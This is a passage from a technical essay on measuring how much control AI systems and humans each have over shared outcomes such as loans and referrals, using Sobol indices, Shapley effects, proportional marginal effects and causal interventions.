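Shares are therefore a poor guide to what a firm should change. In Northcott's plant example, with three fertilizers and three breeds in equal use, fertilizer accounts for 97% of the variance in height. Yet giving the expensive fertilizer to 40% of plants instead of a third raises the average height by 3 units, while switching every plant to the best breed raises it by 5. A farmer who can afford only one of these changes should change the breed. Similarly, a lender choosing between retraining its AI and retraining its officers needs to know what each option would do to its loans, which it can't learn from the current shares.

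Lewontin wanted researchers to study the *norm of reaction* instead, a table of the outcome for each combination of genes and environment. For agents, this is the rule that gives the outcome for each combination of actions. For two yes-or-no decisions, the table has four entries, which are enough to work out the indices for any mix of cases. Lewontin considered such tables impossible to obtain for complex human traits, because nobody can test the same genotype in a variety of environments. AI models are easier to study, since a firm can run identical copies of one model on as many cases as it likes, but the human half of the table remains hard to fill in.

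### How much of a share is convention

The objection is strongest against dividing a single outcome and weaker against dividing variance. When actions are independent, every split under the Harsanyi scheme gives an agent at least its first-order index and at most its total index. The system and its cases determine these limits, and only the position between them is a matter of convention. In the toy loan case, the AI's share must lie between 71% and 74%, so the choice of rule makes little difference. Under joint approval, the share can range from 33% to 67%.

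Some interactions also depend on the scale used for the outcome. The toy officer changes each proposal by a percentage, so on a logarithmic scale the two actions simply add, the interaction vanishes, and every rule gives the AI the same share. Mill's thirty can be divided the same way, since the logarithm of 30 is the logarithm of 5 plus the logarithm of 6. This gives six a 53% share, which few people would find informative. Changing the scale doesn't remove the interaction when the outcome is yes or no, because using different numbers for yes and no leaves every share the same.

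Under the disagreement rule, the limits on each reader's share are 0 and 100%. An equal split would give each reader 50%, but that number comes entirely from the decision to split equally. A clinic that wants to know what drives its referrals to the senior radiologist should treat the AI and the first reader as one unit and look at how often they disagree and on which scans.

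## Shapley effects: averaging over every order

Crediting agents one at a time always splits the total exactly, but the last agent gets all the credit for the interaction. In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed averaging each agent's credit over every possible order. This average is the agent's *Shapley value*, which *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) describes as an a priori evaluation of a player's prospects in a game with several players. When the quantity being divided is the variance of an outcome, statisticians call an agent's share its *Shapley effect*.

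### From orders of arrival to a formula

Owen gives the example of a team of three who together earn 15 million Swiss francs. Any one of them alone would earn 4 million. A and B together would earn 9 million, A and C 10 million, and B and C 11 million. Suppose the three arrive one after another, and each gets credit for the amount by which their arrival raises the team's earnings:

| Order of arrival | A | B | C |
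|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 |

The credits in each row add up to 15, so the averages do too.

Now let v(S) be the value of a group S, and let there be n agents. Agent i's Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

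where the sum runs over all groups S that do not contain i, including the empty one. The second bracket is what agent i adds to the group. The first is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. For A in the team above, it is 1/3 for arriving first, 1/6 for arriving after B only, 1/6 for arriving after C only and 1/3 for arriving last.

To divide control, we take v to be explained variance. An agent "arrives" when an observer learns what it did, so the order of arrival does not depend on who acted first. As a fraction of the total variance, an agent adds its first-order index if the observer learns its action first, and its total index if the observer learns its action last. The Shapley effect averages the agent's contribution over these two positions and all those in between. Statisticians have done this in regression since 1980. They add the predictors in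 every order and average the improvement in fit from each one, as *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* explains.

### How the interactions split

In the earlier example Y = 2A + H + AH, the AI's separate effect has a variance of 4, the human's has a variance of 1, and the interaction has a variance of 1. There are only two orders:

| Action learned first | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
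| AI | 4 | 2 |
| Human | 5 | 1 |
| Average | 4.5 | 1.5 |

The AI's Shapley effect is 4.5 out of 6, or 75%, and the human's is 25%. Each has received half of the interaction.

In 2014 Owen proved that this always happens when the actions are independent. An interaction adds to the explained variance only once the observer knows the actions of everyone involved in it, so the last of them to arrive gets all of it. In a random order each of them is equally likely to be last. On average, then, the members of a group split their interaction equally:

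φᵢ = Σ V_u / |u|

The sum runs over all groups u that contain agent i, and V_u is the variance of the group's term in the Sobol decomposition. In the majority vote of three, each reviewer gets 1/4 from their separate effect plus a third of the three-way interaction, for a total of 1/3. In the toy loan case, the AI gets 2,550 out of 3,500, or 73%.

Like every split under the Harsanyi scheme, the Shapley effect lies between an agent's first-order and total indices when actions are independent. *Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis* adds that it never lies above the midpoint, and that it lies exactly there if the agent takes part only in pairwise interactions. In a standard test function used in the paper, which input ranks highest depends on how interactions are counted. The interaction between the first and third inputs accounts for 24% of the variance, and the second input,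 which acts alone, accounts for 44%. The first input has a first-order index of 31% and a total index of 56%, so it ranks below the second by first-order index and above it by total index. Its Shapley effect is just under 44%, nearly equal to the second's.

A group's value can also be defined as the average variance that remains when the observer knows the actions of everyone outside the group. Song, Nelson and Staum (2016), who named the Shapley effect, used this definition in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*. In the example, the AI now gets 5 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, and the human gets 2 or 1. The averages are again 4.5 and 1.5. The two calculations agree because an agent who joins a group under the second definition adds what it would add under the first by joining everyone else outside that group. Each order in one calculation matches the reverse order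 in the other, and the average includes both. The calculations also agree when actions are correlated, so an analyst who uses Shapley effects does not have to decide which kind of variance reduction matters more.

### The axioms and the case for equal splitting

Shapley derived his formula from three axioms, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives in its *Shapley value* entry. The first includes the rule for agents who add nothing, which most authors now list separately, making four axioms. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the whole, symmetry requires like agents to get like shares, and the null player axiom gives nothing to an agent who adds nothing to any group. Additivity requires that when two value functions are added together, each agent's share is the sum of its shares under the two.

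The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four. How reasonable are they as demands on a division of control?

Efficiency guarantees that the shares add up to the variance being divided, but that total depends on which agents the analyst lists. Suppose that H in the example is luck, not a person. If the analyst lists luck as an agent, the AI gets 75% of the variance. If not, the only explained variance is the AI's own 4, and the AI gets 100% of it. A firm that publishes such shares should also say how much of the variance it divided.

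Symmetry assumes that the value function contains everything relevant about the agents. If a loan needs approval from both an AI and a human, and they approve equally often, each gets half of the variance, even if the law makes the human responsible for the decision. The equal split is acceptable as a description of what the outcomes varied with. The null-player axiom is harmless when actions are independent, because the agents who add nothing are then exactly those with a total index of zero. It causes problems when actions are correlated, as the next section explains.

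Additivity lets a lender add up the variances of several outcomes and each agent's shares of those variances, but the result does not give an agent's share of the variance of the summed outcomes. Suppose a human can only shift an amount H between two loans, so that one loan is A + H and the other is A − H, where A and H are independent and have equal variance. The human accounts for half of the variance of each loan but none of the variance of total lending, which is 2A.

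Endriss (2025), in *Fairness in Coalitional Games*, calls the justifications for the other three axioms convincing but notes that some may disagree with additivity. Splitting the interaction equally depends on additivity. In 2A + H + AH, the AI explains more than the human, so the two are not alike and symmetry does not apply to them directly. Additivity lets us break the value function into parts worth 4, 1 and 1 and divide each separately. The interaction part has value only when both agents are present, so they are alike within it and symmetry gives each half. Someone who rejects additivity could instead split the interaction in proportion to the separate effects, 4 to 1, giving the AI 80% of it and the human 20%.

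In *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects*, Ruess (2024) uses Shapley's approach to measure how much automated decisions, such as lending decisions, depend on traits like gender. He argues that it is the only fair attribution for anyone who accepts four "imperatives". One is that each pair of inputs should share equally in the gain from their interactions, so his argument assumes equal splitting and cannot be used to defend it.

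A better defence of the Shapley value replaces additivity with the requirement that an agent's share depend only on what that agent adds to each group. Suppose the human's separate variance in the example rises from 1 to 4 while the interaction stays at 1. The AI still adds 4 if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value stays at 4.5, but proportional splitting cuts its share from 4.8 to 4.5. Game theorists have proved that the Shapley value is also the only rule that meets this requirement together with efficiency and symmetry. Basteck and Huettner (2023) derived it by instead replacing additivity with the condition that no group of players can gain by shifting value among its subgroups or by having less value to begin with.

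This defence still relies on symmetry. If a contract gives the human the final say, for example, the parties may have good reason to weight the interaction unequally, and no axiom about explained variance can show that they should weight it equally.

### Reporting the interaction as well

Anyone who doubts the equal split can ask to see the interaction next to the shares. Rabitti and Borgonovo (2019), in *A Shapley–Owen Index for Interaction Quantification*, developed an index for this. It builds on a 1972 generalization of the Shapley value by the game theorist Guillermo Owen, who is not the statistician behind the 2014 theorem. For agents i and j and a group S of other agents, the index starts from

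v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

This is the amount that i and j jointly add beyond what each adds separately. The index averages this amount over all groups S, giving each group size the same total weight. When actions are independent, the average equals the pair's own interaction plus half of every three-way interaction that includes both i and j, a third of every such four-way interaction, and so on.

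In 2A + H + AH, the index is 1/6 of the variance, or 17%. The shares of 75% and 25% already include this amount, so a report should present it as a note to them, not as a third share. In the majority vote, each pair of reviewers has an index of 1/8, half of the three-way interaction.

A positive index means that the two agents explain more together than separately. The index is never negative when their actions are independent, so a negative value indicates overlap, as when two AI tools base their recommendations on the same credit file. Ruess uses the index for combinations of traits, because a decision rule can look fair for gender and for ethnicity separately but treat one combination of the two badly.

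### Computing the effects

Ten agents can arrive in more than 3.6 million orders, but they form only 1,023 groups. *Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis* therefore computes the explained variance of each group once, calculates the Harsanyi dividends from these values, and divides each dividend equally among the group's members. For n inputs, the amount of computation grows as 2ⁿ instead of n! × n, so the method is feasible for up to about 20 inputs if the model takes almost no time to run.

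For larger systems, one can sample orders at random. Goda (2020), in *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects*, gave an efficient way to do this when actions are independent. In the form that Hirono and Goda (2026), in *Coupled unbiased MCMC for estimating Shapley effects under dependent inputs*, build on, it works as follows:

1. Draw two full sets of actions and a random order of the agents.
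2. Run the system on the first set.
3. Following the order, replace one agent's action at a time with its action from the second set, and run the system again after each replacement.
4. After each run, take half the squared difference from the first outcome. Credit the agent just replaced with the change in this figure.
5. Repeat with new draws and average the credits.

Suppose the actions in 2A + H + AH are each +1 or −1, the first draw has both at +1, the second has both at −1, and the AI comes first in the order. Changing the AI's action lowers the outcome from 4 to −2, so the AI gets 6²/2 = 18. Changing the human's action then leaves the outcome at −2, so the human gets 0. Over many trials, the averages approach 4.5 for the AI and 1.5 for the human. Each trial takes n + 1 runs with n agents, so 10,000 trials with five agents take 60,000 runs. Sobol's scheme needs 70,000 to estimate both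 of its indices with the same number of trials.

When actions are correlated, swapping would create combinations that never occur. The analyst must instead redraw some actions given the others. Sometimes this means drawing earlier actions given later ones, such as the AI proposals that could have led to a given adjustment by the officer. Hirono and Goda do this with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that settles only gradually into the right distribution, so stopping it early normally biases the result. They remove the bias by running a second walk one step behind the first, using the same random numbers, and correcting for the differences between the two until they meet. They prove that, under suitable conditions, the estimates are unbiased and the expected computing time is finite.

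Rare failures need another approach because random draws seldom produce them. Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, work from a sample of failures and the known distribution of the inputs. They compare how often the values of a group of inputs occur among the failures with how often they occur in general. In a test with 30 correlated inputs and a failure rate of about one in 1,000, they used 5,000 failures and 100 random orders, which required estimates for 2,900 groups out of more than a billion. The most precise version took about an hour and a half on a desktop computer. But in a forest fire model with ten inputs, all three versions of the method missed the reference values. The error bounds do not cover bias from misjudging the distribution of the failures, so it is worth trying the method on a case with a known answer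 before using it on a real system.

The number of orders needed depends on how much an agent's added value varies between orders, not directly on the number of agents. If that value varies over a range of half the total variance, the bound that Monteiro and colleagues use implies that about 1,150 orders are enough to estimate the average to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence, provided the group values are accurate.

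Some developers use a cruder shortcut. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), a paper on training teams of language-model agents, treats estimating every agent's credit as intractable and compares the team's reward with and without one agent. This is the same as always putting that agent last in the order. If a task needs two agents, each gets credit for the whole reward, and the credits add up to twice what the team earned.

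### Who counts as an agent

Shapley values also depend on the list of agents. Suppose a result has a value of 1 if a human and an AI both take part and 0 otherwise. Whichever agent is added second gets the full value, so each averages 1/2. Suppose the AI's vendor then lists its search component and its writing component as two agents, both required. Each of the three agents comes last in a third of the orders. Although nobody does anything differently, the human's share falls to 1/3 and the vendor's rises to 2/3.

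*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) analyses the same problem among sellers of training data who pose as several sellers. If one of n equally necessary sellers splits into k, its total payment grows by a factor of nk/(n + k − 1). Burnat and Davidson prove that no payment rule can both give every listed seller its exact Shapley value and ensure that nobody gains by splitting.

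How much listing the AI's components separately changes the human's share of explained variance depends on the interactions. In the clinic that refers a scan when the AI and the human disagree, suppose the AI flags a scan whenever its two independent components disagree, and each component is evenly split between yes and no. Listing the components separately cuts the human's share from 50% to 33%. The effect is much smaller when a loan needs approval from both the AI and the human. If the AI approves a loan only when two independent components both approve, and each approves 71% of the time, the AI as a whole approves half of the loans. Listing the components separately then cuts the human's share from 50% to 49%. In both cases, the human's first-order and total indices stay the same however the vendor lists the components, and the human's share must remain between them.

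Splitting can also backfire. Suppose two voters have five votes each and a proposal needs six, so each holds half of the power. If one splits into five voters with one vote each, the other needs only one of them to win. The five together then hold just 1/6 of the power, by a formula in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014). Copying is safer for the owner than splitting. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that when additional resources bring diminishing returns, listing a redundant copy never lowers the owner's total.

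The Banzhaf measure gives equal weight to every group an agent could join. In the example of the human and the AI, it removes the vendor's gain from splitting the AI in two. The two components get 1/4 each, so the vendor still has 1/2. But the human's share drops to 1/4, and the three shares add up to only 3/4.

A more direct remedy is to group agents by owner and count each owner once, which restores the human's 1/2. Burnat and Davidson tested a version of this on simulated data markets where sellers submitted copies and near-copies. Under ordinary Shapley payments, the cheating sellers received 1.74 times what they would have earned by reporting honestly, and grouping reduced this to 0.96 times. Copies can be detected by their similarity, but when a seller divides a dataset without overlap, detection requires other evidence, such as linked accounts or licence records. A firm that buys AI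 tools under contract can group them more easily because it knows who supplies each one.

The *Owen value*, also due to Guillermo Owen, divides each owner's share among that owner's agents. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) describes it as a two-step process in which the groups first receive Shapley values as if each were a single player, and each group then divides its share among its members. In the example, the vendor's components get 1/4 each and the human keeps 1/2. Averaging only over orders in which each owner's agents arrive together gives the same numbers. *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (2025) lists two symmetry axioms for this rule, one for members of the same group and one for whole groups.

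Treating groups symmetrically suits some questions better than others. Suppose a diagnosis needs five hospital doctors and one vendor's AI, all equally necessary. If each agent is counted separately, the doctors together get 5/6 of the value. Grouping them by owner gives the hospital 1/2, or 1/10 per doctor. Grouping makes sense if the hospital and the vendor are dividing a bill, because the hospital's share should not grow with the number of doctors it lists. If the hospital built the AI itself, grouping by owner gives it 100%, and we can't tell from that how much its doctors contributed compared with the AI.

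## Correlated actions: copies, followers and bystanders

Sobol indices are shares of the outcome's variance only if agents act independently, and agents who work on the same cases seldom do. A loan officer who has read a high proposal from the AI tends to file a high amount. Two reviewers who have never met often agree because they read the same credit report. Two AI tools from different vendors may run on the same model, which makes them close to copies.

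Even different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one dataset, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more correlated errors, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Part of this correlation is automatic, because each error is the forecast minus the result, and the result is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

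### Indices that no longer add up

Let Y = A + H, where the AI's action A and the human's action H are normally distributed, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. The variance of Y is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 3.2.

Someone who learns A also learns something about H. Given A, H averages 0.6A, so the outcome averages 1.6A. This average has a variance of 2.56, so the AI's first-order index is 0.8. Given H, A still has a variance of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, so the AI's total index is 0.2. The human's indices are the same. Each agent's first-order index is now larger than its total index, which reverses the usual order, and the first-order indices add up to 1.6.

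| Correlation | First-order index of each | Total index of each | Shapley effect of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 20% | 50% |

*Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss, 2021) represents the problem as two overlapping circles. At a correlation of 0.6, each agent has 20% of the variance to itself and the overlap is 60%. The first-order indices count the overlap twice, the total indices leave it out, and the Shapley effects give half of it to each agent. The picture fails for negative correlations. At −0.6, for example, the overlap would have to be −60%. The indices then look like those of two agents who interact strongly, although the rule only adds their actions. Hirono and Goda note that a Shapley effect does not separate interaction from correlation.

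Both indices still measure what they were designed to measure. An auditor who reads only the AI's log can remove 80% of the variance, and one who has already read the human's log can remove another 20% by reading the AI's. But a small total index no longer means that a firm can safely replace an agent with a fixed action. If H always equals A, both total indices are 0, which Cho and Joseph interpret as redundancy: an observer who knows one action learns nothing from the other. Yet fixing the AI's action at its mean, while the human acts as before, would halve every outcome's distance from the mean. By Sobol's measure, the damage is 25% of the variance.

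*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) derives formulas for how correlation changes the three measures. In one of its examples, one input has twice the standard deviation of the other. If the more variable input is the AI's action and the other is the human's, the AI's share is 80% and the human's is 20% when the actions are independent. The Shapley effects are 63% and 37% at a correlation of 0.6, and equal at a correlation of 1.

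At a correlation of −0.8, all three measures return to 80% and 20%, the same as if the two acted independently, although the variance of the outcome has fallen from 5 to 1.8. Indices that add up to 100% therefore don't show that the two acted independently.

In all these examples, the Shapley effect lies between the first-order and total indices, whichever of the two is larger. Iooss and Prieur call this the "sandwich effect" and show that it can fail. In their counterexample, Y = X₁ + X₂X₃, the inputs each have variance 1 and only X₁ and X₃ are correlated. At a correlation of 0.7, X₃ has a first-order index of 24.5%, a total index of 25.5% and a Shapley effect of 29%. The two indices therefore don't reliably bound how much an agent's share can vary with the choice of rule.

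### Copied votes

In the majority vote of three independent reviewers, each had a first-order index of 1/4, a total index of 1/2 and a Shapley effect of 1/3. Now suppose that two of the reviewers are AIs that run the same model on the same file and always vote alike. The third is a human who votes exactly as before, independently of the AIs. The two AIs always form a majority, so all three of the human's figures drop to 0.

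An observer who knows either AI's vote can tell the result, so each AI has a first-order index of 1. But each has a total index of 0, because its vote adds no information once the observer knows its copy's vote. In a random order, each AI is equally likely to come before its copy and get all the credit, so each has a Shapley effect of 1/2.

With independent votes, the total index was also the chance of casting the deciding vote, but that is no longer true for the AIs. Flipping one AI's vote and leaving its copy's alone would change the result whenever the copy and the human disagreed, which is half the time. Each AI's total index is 0 because the copies always vote the same way, so the records contain no case where only one of their votes changes.

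The human loses most of their influence even if the copies are imperfect. If the AIs agree in 90% of cases, the human casts the deciding vote in the other 10% and has a Shapley effect of 4%, compared with 48% for each AI. If the second AI were set up to always vote against the first, their votes would cancel out and the human would decide every case.

Equal shares for copies follow from a general result by Owen and Clémentine Prieur in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*. If each of two actions can be worked out from the other, they have the same Shapley effect, however unequal their weights in the rule. In their example, the outcome is 10⁶x₁ + x₂, where x₁ = 10⁶x₂. They consider the equal split reasonable because either input alone determines the outcome.

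Adding copies can also reduce the shares of agents who are not copied, much as listing an AI's components separately can. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) gives an example in which sellers list the same data twice. Similarly, in Y = A + H with a correlation of 0.6, the human's Shapley effect falls from 50% to 40% if the firm logs the AI's action under two names, and to 25% if it uses ten. With independent actions it would stay at 50%, because the extra names would only split the AI's half. *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* (2023) traces the incentive to copy to value functions that credit an input with what it reveals about other inputs.

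### Decompositions for dependent inputs

An alternative to averaging over orders is to extend the Sobol decomposition to correlated actions. The terms for different agents may then be correlated, so the variance of the outcome includes their covariances, which the method has to assign to agents. Owen and Prieur argue against this approach on two grounds.

An agent's importance can be negative. For Y = A + H, each agent gets the variance of its own action plus the covariance of the two actions. Suppose the AI's proposals (A) have a standard deviation of 2, the officer's adjustments (H) have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is −0.8 because the officer mostly cuts high proposals and raises low ones. The covariance is then −1.6, so the AI gets 4 − 1.6 = 2.4 and the officer gets 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. Out of a total of 1.8, their shares are 133% and −33%. An agent with no effect would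 get 0 and so rank above the officer, which Owen and Prieur regard as a conceptual flaw.

The negative number shows that the officer's adjustments offset the AI's proposals, which can't be seen from the officer's Shapley effect of 20%. But adding the officer's adjustments lowers the variance of the loans from 4 to 1.8, a drop of 55%, so −33% does not measure how much the officer narrows their spread.

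Shapley effects are never negative because they value a group of actions by the variance it explains, and knowing one more action never reduces explained variance. If a group's value is instead the variance of the sum of its members' actions, Shapley's formula gives the officer the same −33%.

Owen and Prieur also object that the extended decomposition requires that any actions the agents might take separately can also occur together. Their counterexample is sea turtles, which can be male or carry eggs but not both. Many workflows also rule out some combinations. Suppose an AI approves 40% of loan applications outright and passes the rest to an officer, who approves another 10% of the original total. The officer never approves a loan that the AI has already approved. Pick-freeze sampling fails too, because once the AI has approved a loan there is no other action by the officer to draw. Shapley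 effects still exist, and Owen and Prieur's formula gives the AI 78% and the officer 22%. These shares look sensible, since the AI made 80% of the approvals.

Even normally distributed actions violate a strict form of the requirement if they are correlated at all. This is a strong argument for using Shapley effects to get shares that always exist, add up and stay above zero, but it does not show that the shares go to the right agents.

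### A share for a bystander

Suppose a lender always pays out the amount the AI proposes. An officer also files an amount for each loan, but nobody uses it. The two amounts are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.9.

The officer's amount explains 0.9² = 81% of the variance if an observer learns it first, and nothing more if the observer learns it second. The officer's Shapley effect is the average, 40.5%, and the AI's is 59.5%. Iooss and Prieur found that, in general, a bystander whose correlation with the only active input is ρ has a Shapley effect of ρ²/2. The lender could truthfully publish a human share of about 40% for loans that no human influenced.

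The null-player axiom does not prevent this, because the officer adds 81% to the empty group. Statisticians call the problem "Shapley's joke" or a violation of the exclusion property, which requires that an input missing from the equation get a share of zero.

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, call it "correlation distortion" and reject the claim that Shapley values solve the problems caused by correlated inputs. They also show that the distortion can work in the other direction. If a hundred inputs are identical and only one of them enters the equation, that one gets a Shapley effect of 1%. This is a counterexample to Iooss and Prieur's advice that an input with a Shapley effect close to zero makes no significant contribution, so the advice is safe only if the agent has few near-copies.

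Verdinelli and Wasserman's own correction is to calculate the total index as if the agent's action had its usual distribution but were independent of everyone else's. The unused officer then gets 0. In the vote with two identical AIs, each AI gets 1/2 and the human gets 0, which are their chances of casting the deciding vote. The correction is easy when the rule is known, as it is for a vote. Otherwise, the analyst must estimate outcomes for combinations of actions that seldom or never occur, such as a large increase by the officer on an already high proposal. Verdinelli and Wasserman call the correction a "Faustian bargain" because removing the effect of correlation introduces other biases. They ultimately recommend a rescaled total index as the simplest and most reliable choice. It does not divide the variance into shares that add up, but they don't think anyone should expect that of a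 measure of importance.

### Proportional marginal effects

When shares must add up, *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* offers a different remedy. It still adds agents one at a time but weights the possible orders unequally.

Let T(S) be the total index of a group S, the fraction of the variance that remains, on average, when an observer knows the actions of everyone outside the group. Credit each agent who joins the group with the rise in T. The Shapley effect is the plain average of these credits, while the *proportional marginal effect* is a weighted average, with each order weighted in proportion to

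1 / [T(first agent) × T(first two agents) × … × T(all agents)]

Orders that begin with an agent whose total index is low get the most weight, and in those orders that agent's credit is small. For two agents, the result is simply

PME_A = T_A / (T_A + T_H)

In the bystander case, the AI's total index is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 and the officer's is 0, so the AI gets 100% and the officer gets 0%. The paper proves that agents on whom the outcome does not depend always get zero, provided no agent's action is fully determined by the others'. An agent with a tiny effect also gets a tiny share. Cho and Joseph give the example Y = X₁ + X₂ + 0.001X₃, where the correlation between X₁ and X₃ is 0.9. The Shapley effect of X₃ is 20%, but its proportional marginal effect is less than one millionth.

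This requires giving up the additivity axiom. Unlike Shapley effects, the shares also depend on the choice of value function. If we apply the proportional rule to explained variance instead of total indices, the unused officer gets 0.81/1.81, or 45%, even more than under Shapley.

The proportional rule is a remedy for correlated actions, but it also changes the shares of agents who act independently, where correlation can't justify the change. In Y = 2A + H + AH, the total indices are 5/6 and 2/6, so the AI gets 71% and the human gets 29%, compared with 75% and 25% under Shapley. The human receives 71% of the interaction, even though the AI has the larger separate effect. This happens because both total indices include the whole interaction, and scaling them down by the same percentage takes more from the AI, whose index is larger.

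Near-copies cause a more practical difficulty. The officer's share stays at 0 as the officer's correlation with the AI approaches 1, but jumps to 50% for an exact copy. Cho and Joseph show that when both total indices are close to zero, the limit of the shares depends on how the indices approach zero, so small errors in the data can move the shares a long way. At a correlation of 0.99, the AI's total index is only 2%. If sampling error put the officer's total index at 1% instead of 0, the officer's share would rise from 0 to a third.

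Real records also contain variation that no listed agent accounts for, and this inflates every total index, including a bystander's. Cho and Joseph's version, called PRIME, first selects the inputs that seem to improve predictions and assigns zero to the others. It then subtracts an estimate of the noise and divides the remaining variation among the selected inputs. In simulations with 100 candidate inputs, five of them active, the selection step picked exactly those five more often than four competing methods did. The theory behind it requires a unique smallest set of sufficient inputs, which exact copies rule out.

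In practice, the proportional rule tends to give correlated inputs more widely differing shares. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* compares the two measures on a model of a robot arm with four strongly correlated joint angles. The angles had Shapley effects of 6% to 10% and proportional marginal effects of 5% to 15%. All four angles enter the equation, so the wider range is not obviously more accurate. Foucault, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2023), in *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, applied both measures to software that estimates radiation doses from children's CT scans and concluded that they complement each other. If an agent has a large Shapley effect but a proportional marginal effect of zero, its action is correlated with the outcome only through what other agents do.

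### Followers and leaders

That combination does not reveal whether the agent led the others or followed them. Consider three lenders that always pay out the AI's amount, each with an officer whose own amounts have a correlation of 0.9 with the AI's:

- At Northbank, the officer reads the AI's amount and then files a similar one, which nobody uses.
- At Southbank, the officer files an amount first, and the AI uses it as a starting point.
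- At Eastbank, the officer and the AI work from the same credit report, and neither sees the other's amount.

The officers at Northbank and Eastbank have no influence on the loans, while at Southbank 81% of the variance in the loans comes from the officer. Yet the joint distribution of the officer's amount, the AI's amount and the loan can be identical at all three banks. When it is, every officer has a first-order index of 81%, a total index of 0, a Shapley effect of 40.5% and a proportional marginal effect of 0. The proportional marginal effect therefore corrects Shapley's joke at Northbank but fails to show the officer's influence at Southbank.

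None of these measures can distinguish a follower from a leader, even with a larger sample of the same records. Timestamps would show that the Northbank officer acts after the AI and so cannot have influenced it, but they would not distinguish Southbank from an Eastbank where the officer happens to finish first. Someone would have to change the officer's amount and see whether the AI's amount changes too.

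## Interventions: separating what an agent added from what it passed on

Northbank, Southbank and Eastbank can have identical records even though only Southbank's officer influences the loans. An analyst has to specify how each action comes about to divide control in a way that reflects this difference.

A *structural model* does this with one equation for each action and one for the outcome. Each equation gives a variable as a function of its direct causes and a *noise term*, which covers everything else that makes the variable differ from case to case. The noise terms are independent of one another. The equations can be drawn as a *causal graph*, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. No chain of arrows may lead back to its starting point, so when an AI and a human take turns revising a draft, each round needs its own variables.

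An *intervention*, written do(A = a), replaces the equation for A with the value a and leaves the other equations alone. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) describes it as forcing variables to take specific values independently of their natural causes. If A is the AI's choice and Y is the outcome, the ordinary average E[Y | A = a] covers only the cases in which the AI happened to choose a, while E[Y | do(A = a)] covers all cases, with the AI made to choose a. The two averages can differ when something that influences the AI's choice also affects the outcome by another route.

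### Three stories behind the same records

Take Y = A + H again, where the AI's action A and the human's action H are normally distributed with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6. Let e_A and e_H be independent noise terms, also with variance 1. At least three structural models fit:

- The human partly follows the AI: A = e_A and H = 0.6A + 0.8e_H.
- The AI partly follows the human: H = e_H and A = 0.6H + 0.8e_A.
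- Both follow a briefing B, which has variance 1: A = √0.6 B + √0.4 e_A and H = √0.6 B + √0.4 e_H.

The joint distribution of A, H and Y is the same in all three, so every measure based on that distribution is the same too. In the records, outcomes are 1.6 units higher on average when the AI's action is one unit higher. Interventions give different results:

| Average change in the outcome | Human follows AI | AI follows human | Both follow a briefing |
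|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the AI's action by 1 | 1.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Raise the human's action by 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 |

Shapley effects do not distinguish what an agent added from what it passed on, because they are based on observed averages. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) explains that these averages look the same when the causal direction is reversed.

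### What an agent added itself

Janzing and colleagues trace the outcome's variance back to the noise terms. They substitute the equations into one another until only noise is left on the right-hand side. When the human follows the AI, this gives

Y = A + 0.6A + 0.8e_H = 1.6e_A + 0.8e_H

The two parts are independent, with variances of 2.56 and 0.64, which add up to the total of 3.2. The AI's *intrinsic contribution* is therefore 80% and the human's is 20%. The AI gets credit for its own action and for what the human copied from it, while the human gets credit only for departing from the AI's lead. If the AI follows the human, the shares are reversed. If both follow the briefing,

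Y = 2√0.6 B + √0.4 e_A + √0.4 e_H

and the variances are 2.4, 0.4 and 0.4. The briefing then accounts for 75% and each agent for 12.5%.

Janzing and colleagues give the example of three authors who work on a text in turn. A later author adds one section but could also have corrected the others. An intervention on that author's version could therefore change the whole manuscript, but the author's intrinsic contribution is only the added section. Saha, Rathore and colleagues (2025) use a similar example in *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks*, a relay race in which each runner hands over the baton late. To find the middle runner's own part in the delay, they compare the actual finish with one in which that runner passes on the inherited delay but adds none.

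With more complicated equations, the noise terms can interact. The amount that one of them explains then depends on which others are already known. For agent j and a group T of other agents, Janzing and colleagues start from

E[Var(Y | noise of T)] − E[Var(Y | noise of T and j)]

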